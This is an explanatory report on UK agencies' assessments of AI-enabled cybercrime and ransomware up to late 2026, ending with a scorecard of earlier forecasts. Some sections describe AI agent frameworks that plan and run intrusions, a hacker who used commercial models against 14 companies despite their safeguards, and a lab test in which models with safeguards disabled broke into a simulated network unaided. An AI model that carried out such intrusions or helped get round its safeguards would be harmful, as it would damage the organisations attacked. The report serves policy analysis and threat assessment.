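In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, published in March 2025, lead author Burton (2025) and his colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) proposed a way to fill the gap in the official record. They thought criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, especially in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. They had spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*.

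The Alan Turing Institute called for an AI Crime Taskforce inside the NCCU. It would collect data from all UK law enforcement bodies on how criminal groups used AI, work with industry to make the technology harder for criminals to adopt, and help police use AI against them. The Home Office would fund the taskforce, which would also record which tools criminals were using and where they were spreading (UKAuthority, *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce*, 2025). The NCA has never published figures on this, but it could have based them on those records.

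In April 2025, the NCA told the technology news site The Stack that it would closely examine the recommendations. A spokesperson pointed to existing work under Alex Murray, an NCA director and the national policing lead for AI, whose strategy covered the use of AI by both criminals and police. The agency did not commit to a taskforce, and neither it nor the Home Office appears to have announced one since.

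The government has instead funded bodies with other purposes. In January 2026, the Home Office announced £115 million for Police.AI, a national centre that will test AI tools and supply them to the 43 police forces in England and Wales (Science and Technology in Policing, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker*, 2026). The closest thing to the taskforce is probably the Online Crime Centre, which the Home Office and the NCA were due to launch that April. It brings together police, intelligence agencies and companies to share data, but it targets online fraud (Markson, *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad*, 2026).

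## Have later assessments found that AI lowered the barrier to ransomware?

The NCA now says that AI is lowering barriers to entry across serious and organised crime, but it found no overall increase in the cybercrime threat in 2024 or 2025. The NCSC did not report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks until November 2026. If AI did make ransomware easier for beginners in the two years after the agencies' warning, the effect was small or hidden by other changes, such as police action against the largest ransomware groups.

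### The first year after the warning

The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2025 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2025) covers September 2023 to October 2024, with some material from as late as December. The NCA wrote that criminals had not yet widely adopted generative AI and that it had not become part of most offending. The main exception was child sexual abuse, where offenders increasingly used it to make images. For other crimes, the NCA was almost certain that generative AI had the potential to make offenders more capable, which is a weaker claim than saying it had done so.

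The NCA received 547 reports of ransomware incidents in the UK in the year to October 2024, compared with 560 the year before. These figures miss many attacks, and other official counts for 2023 are much higher. Still, if AI had brought in many new attackers, the number of reports would probably have risen.

The NCA gave the police much of the credit. The agency and its international partners had shut down the infrastructure of LockBit, until then the most prolific ransomware group ever, with more than 2,350 victims in 112 countries. They also undermined other criminals' trust in LockBit, which matters because affiliates depend on the service they rent. Law enforcement also disrupted BlackCat, another major group. Graeme Biggar wrote that such operations had stopped the "seemingly unstoppable growth in cybercrime". The cyber chapter makes a weaker claim, that the operations helped keep the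 number of attacks nearly static.

This makes the flat total hard to interpret, because AI could have helped some criminals while the police stopped others. The National Crime Agency also saw more ransomware groups after the disruptions, none with a market share close to LockBit's. The NCA described the market as splintering, so many of the new groups were probably the same people working under new names rather than newcomers helped by a lower barrier.

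The NCA judged it almost certain that the threat from criminals in the UK and other English-speaking countries had increased since 2023, although the UK still had few technically capable ones compared with Russia. It attributed the increase to "The Com", a loose online subculture, without citing AI as a cause. Members of The Com mostly gain access through phishing, deceptive phone calls and SIM swapping (taking over a victim's phone number).

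AI does not feature in the NCA's example of an easy first cybercrime either. Customers with little technical skill could pay a website called digitaldistress.su to knock other sites offline. Police in Northern Ireland arrested a 17-year-old administrator, and the NCA then secretly ran a copy of the site to collect the customers' details. In June 2025, William Lyne of the NCA also said that barriers to entry were falling, but did not attribute this to generative AI.

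### Do the NCA's 2026 findings fit together?

In its 2026 assessment, the NCA wrote that AI tools and language models "are lowering barriers to entry" by giving people with limited technical expertise what they need to offend. Like the NCSC in January 2024, it stated this as fact, without a term from the probability yardstick. The same assessment found, however, that the overall capabilities of cyber criminals did not increase in 2025. Its page on online crime, *SOC Online*, reported only "incremental improvements" in what AI-generated malware could do.

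These statements seem to conflict, since giving a beginner the capability to offend increases capability. Part of the explanation is that the claim about barriers covers all serious and organised crime. The NCA said AI use was most visible in child sexual abuse and fraud, and mentioned cybercrime only in a list of other crimes that AI was enabling. AI could therefore have lowered barriers to crime in general while making little difference to ransomware.

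The NCA does not treat the number of offenders as a separate factor when it measures threat. Its view of overall capability depends heavily on the established groups, so a few hundred beginners making crude attacks might hardly change it. James Babbage's claim that AI was increasing the number of cyber criminals could therefore be correct without showing up in the assessment.

The NCA's comparison of threats covers October 2024 to September 2025, but other parts of the document use some intelligence from as late as March 2026. If criminals got better at using AI in the winter of 2025–26, that could have influenced the statement about barriers but not the comparison.

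The findings can all be true only if AI had made little difference to serious cybercrime by September 2025. They are harder to reconcile with Biggar's introduction, in which he wrote that technology was driving a "large-scale transformation" of serious and organised crime. The NCA's comparison shows no such change in the cybercrime threat.

### The attacks on British companies

The harm from ransomware did increase. Attacks hit Marks & Spencer, Co-op, Jaguar Land Rover and Collins Aerospace in 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion, more than any previous cyber incident. The company reported about £196 million in direct costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The NCSC said the attack was one reason the economy grew by only 0.1% in the third quarter.

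The NCA said that most ransomware attacks in 2025 were no more serious than those of 2024, but that changes in some criminals' methods caused very serious harm. Biggar linked the increase to more sophisticated social engineering. According to the NCA, criminals from English-speaking countries had used it to get victims' passwords and enter their systems. Their native English and understanding of their victims gave them an advantage. For example, a caller who sounds like a British employee may find it easier to persuade an IT help desk to reset a password. Once inside, the criminals used ransomware that others had developed. The NCA did not say which of the four companies' attackers had used these methods.

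The method needs little technical skill and no AI. These attackers already had much of what AI offers to criminals abroad. The NCA said that AI translation was reducing language barriers, and that automated emails could be tailored to many victims and get past filters. This could help a Russian-speaking group write more convincingly to British staff, although an email is easier to fake than a live conversation. The attacks of 2025 show that better social engineering can do great damage, but they are not evidence that AI had improved it.

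### The NCSC's forecasts to 2027 and 2028

The NCSC has made several new forecasts since January 2024. The main ones are below.

| Published | Forecast | Yardstick term |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI will keep making parts of cyber attacks more effective and efficient, to 2027 | Almost certain |
| May 2025 | Attackers' use of AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks, to 2027 | Highly likely |
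| May 2025 | Attackers will fully automate advanced attacks, to 2027 | Unlikely |
| June 2026 | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, by 2028 | Likely |
| November 2026 | Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, by 2028 | Highly likely |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, by 2028 | Highly likely |

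In May 2025, the NCSC was still mainly forecasting improvements to existing methods. According to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, it thought criminals and states were almost certainly using AI to research vulnerabilities, study victims, develop malware and deceive people. It rated a resulting increase in the volume and impact of attacks as highly likely, slightly below its January 2024 rating of "almost certain". It also expected a "digital divide" between organisations that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and those that fell behind.

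"Unlikely" on the yardstick still allows roughly a one in three chance of fully automated advanced attacks within about two years.

By June 2026, the NCSC was warning about attacks on old equipment. It thought attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. In November it published its Annual Review and a new assessment to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), repeats the theme of the earlier forecasts, that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work on a larger scale.

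The forecast about infrastructure is the boldest, and it is easier to check than the January 2024 statement that novices would "contribute" to the ransomware threat, because one attack on a power company or hospital would confirm it. It is still somewhat ambiguous, since "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that AI wrote or malware that uses a model while it runs. The forecast also differs from the NCSC's view in January 2024 that AI would give organised criminals only minimal help with malware. It must rest largely on expected progress, since the NCA had seen only incremental improvements.

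However, it provides little evidence about whether AI lowered the barrier to entry, because an experienced group could carry out such an attack just as well as a newcomer, and probably better.

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne based this on technology companies finding and fixing far more flaws. Some companies were fixing hundreds in one update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix also gives attackers a flaw to look for on machines that have not been updated. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

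Attackers do not appear to have needed new methods in the incidents that the NCSC recorded in the year to 31 August 2026. The NCSC received 1,831 reports, helped with 337 of them and rated 80 as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, or the exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services, according to Constantin. AI could have helped attackers with any of these methods.

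### The rise since September 2026

Three weeks after the Annual Review, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using old flaws. When officials made a seemingly contradictory statement at the start of the month, they had been looking for a rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model plan an attack, run hacking tools, read the results and decide what to try next. Developers built them so companies could test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC named five others, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

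The NCSC attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to the widely available frameworks, along with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. In January 2024, it had already expected a market of this kind to develop. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

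The NCSC wrote that the hacking tools gave attackers "no new capability", but also that the frameworks provided "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because the individual tools are ordinary and already available to a typical attacker, while the uplift comes from having AI operate them. The AI works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns from failed attempts and costs little to run repeatedly.

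This mostly saves time for a skilled attacker. A beginner might gain more, because knowing which tool to use next is a large part of the skill. However, the NCSC did not say that beginners caused the rise, and Martin does not say how many attacks there were or how many involved ransomware. The attacks are also "noisy", meaning easy to detect, and the NCSC thought that good basic security would stop nearly all of them. Much like the ransomware attacks of 2023, they are therefore most dangerous to poorly protected organisations.

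### Two tests of automation

The security researchers OALABS (2026) described a lone hacker who used commercial AI models against at least 14 companies. The case suggests that one person with AI can take on work that might otherwise need a team. It would be good evidence of a lower barrier only if the hacker had been a beginner, since an experienced person might attack 14 companies by working faster. The case also shows that the safeguards on commercial models did not prevent all serious misuse.

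The other test comes from a laboratory. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had gone through a security review. The researchers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one themselves.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped its twelfth attempt, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

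The test conditions favoured the models. The researchers had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public from using the models for hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company might notice an intruder within those five hours. The test also did not cover the business side of ransomware.

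Even so, the result seriously challenges the NCSC's older view that AI would not help novices move through a network. It also removes much of the technical basis for the May 2025 forecast about automation, though it does not disprove that forecast, which concerned real attacks. The NCSC seems to agree that something important has changed. In its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of the most advanced models changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

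A criminal could not simply repeat the experiment, because the public version of the model has its safeguards turned on. How long those safeguards protect companies depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, and in July they were only months behind.

### Scoring the January 2024 judgements

The scores below use evidence published by early December 2026. "Untestable" means that the agencies worded the claim too loosely to check, or have not published the figures needed to check it.

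| January 2024 judgement | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes social engineering more effective and harder to detect | Borne out | The NCA reports better scripts and translation, and emails that get past filters, but gives no measure of the effect |
| Markets will make AI-enabled capability available | Borne out, perhaps late | The NCSC found attackers using ready-made frameworks with open or resold models |
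| Attackers are unlikely to achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 | Borne out | The NCA saw no widespread use of generative AI in 2024 |
| Only well-resourced attackers will manage sophisticated uses | Held at first, then overtaken | The NCA saw no increase in overall capability in 2025, but cheap models and frameworks spread in 2026 |
| Attacks on the UK will do more damage because AI speeds up the analysis of stolen data | Not borne out | Harm rose in 2025, but the NCA linked this to social engineering |
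| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Untestable | No published count separates the effect of AI from other causes |
| Better access for novices will contribute to ransomware | Untestable | Neither agency has published how many attackers were novices |
| AI services are increasing the number of cyber criminals (Babbage) | Untestable | The NCA has published no count of offenders |
| Another cybercrime is unlikely to replace ransomware in 2024 (NCA) | Borne out | The NCA found that none had |

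The score for volume and impact may look harsh because it excludes the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. The NCSC's forecast ran only to January 2026 at the latest. It would look considerably better over three years instead of two. It is too early to say the same of the forecast about novices and ransomware, because the NCSC has reported more attacks that use AI without saying who carried them out.
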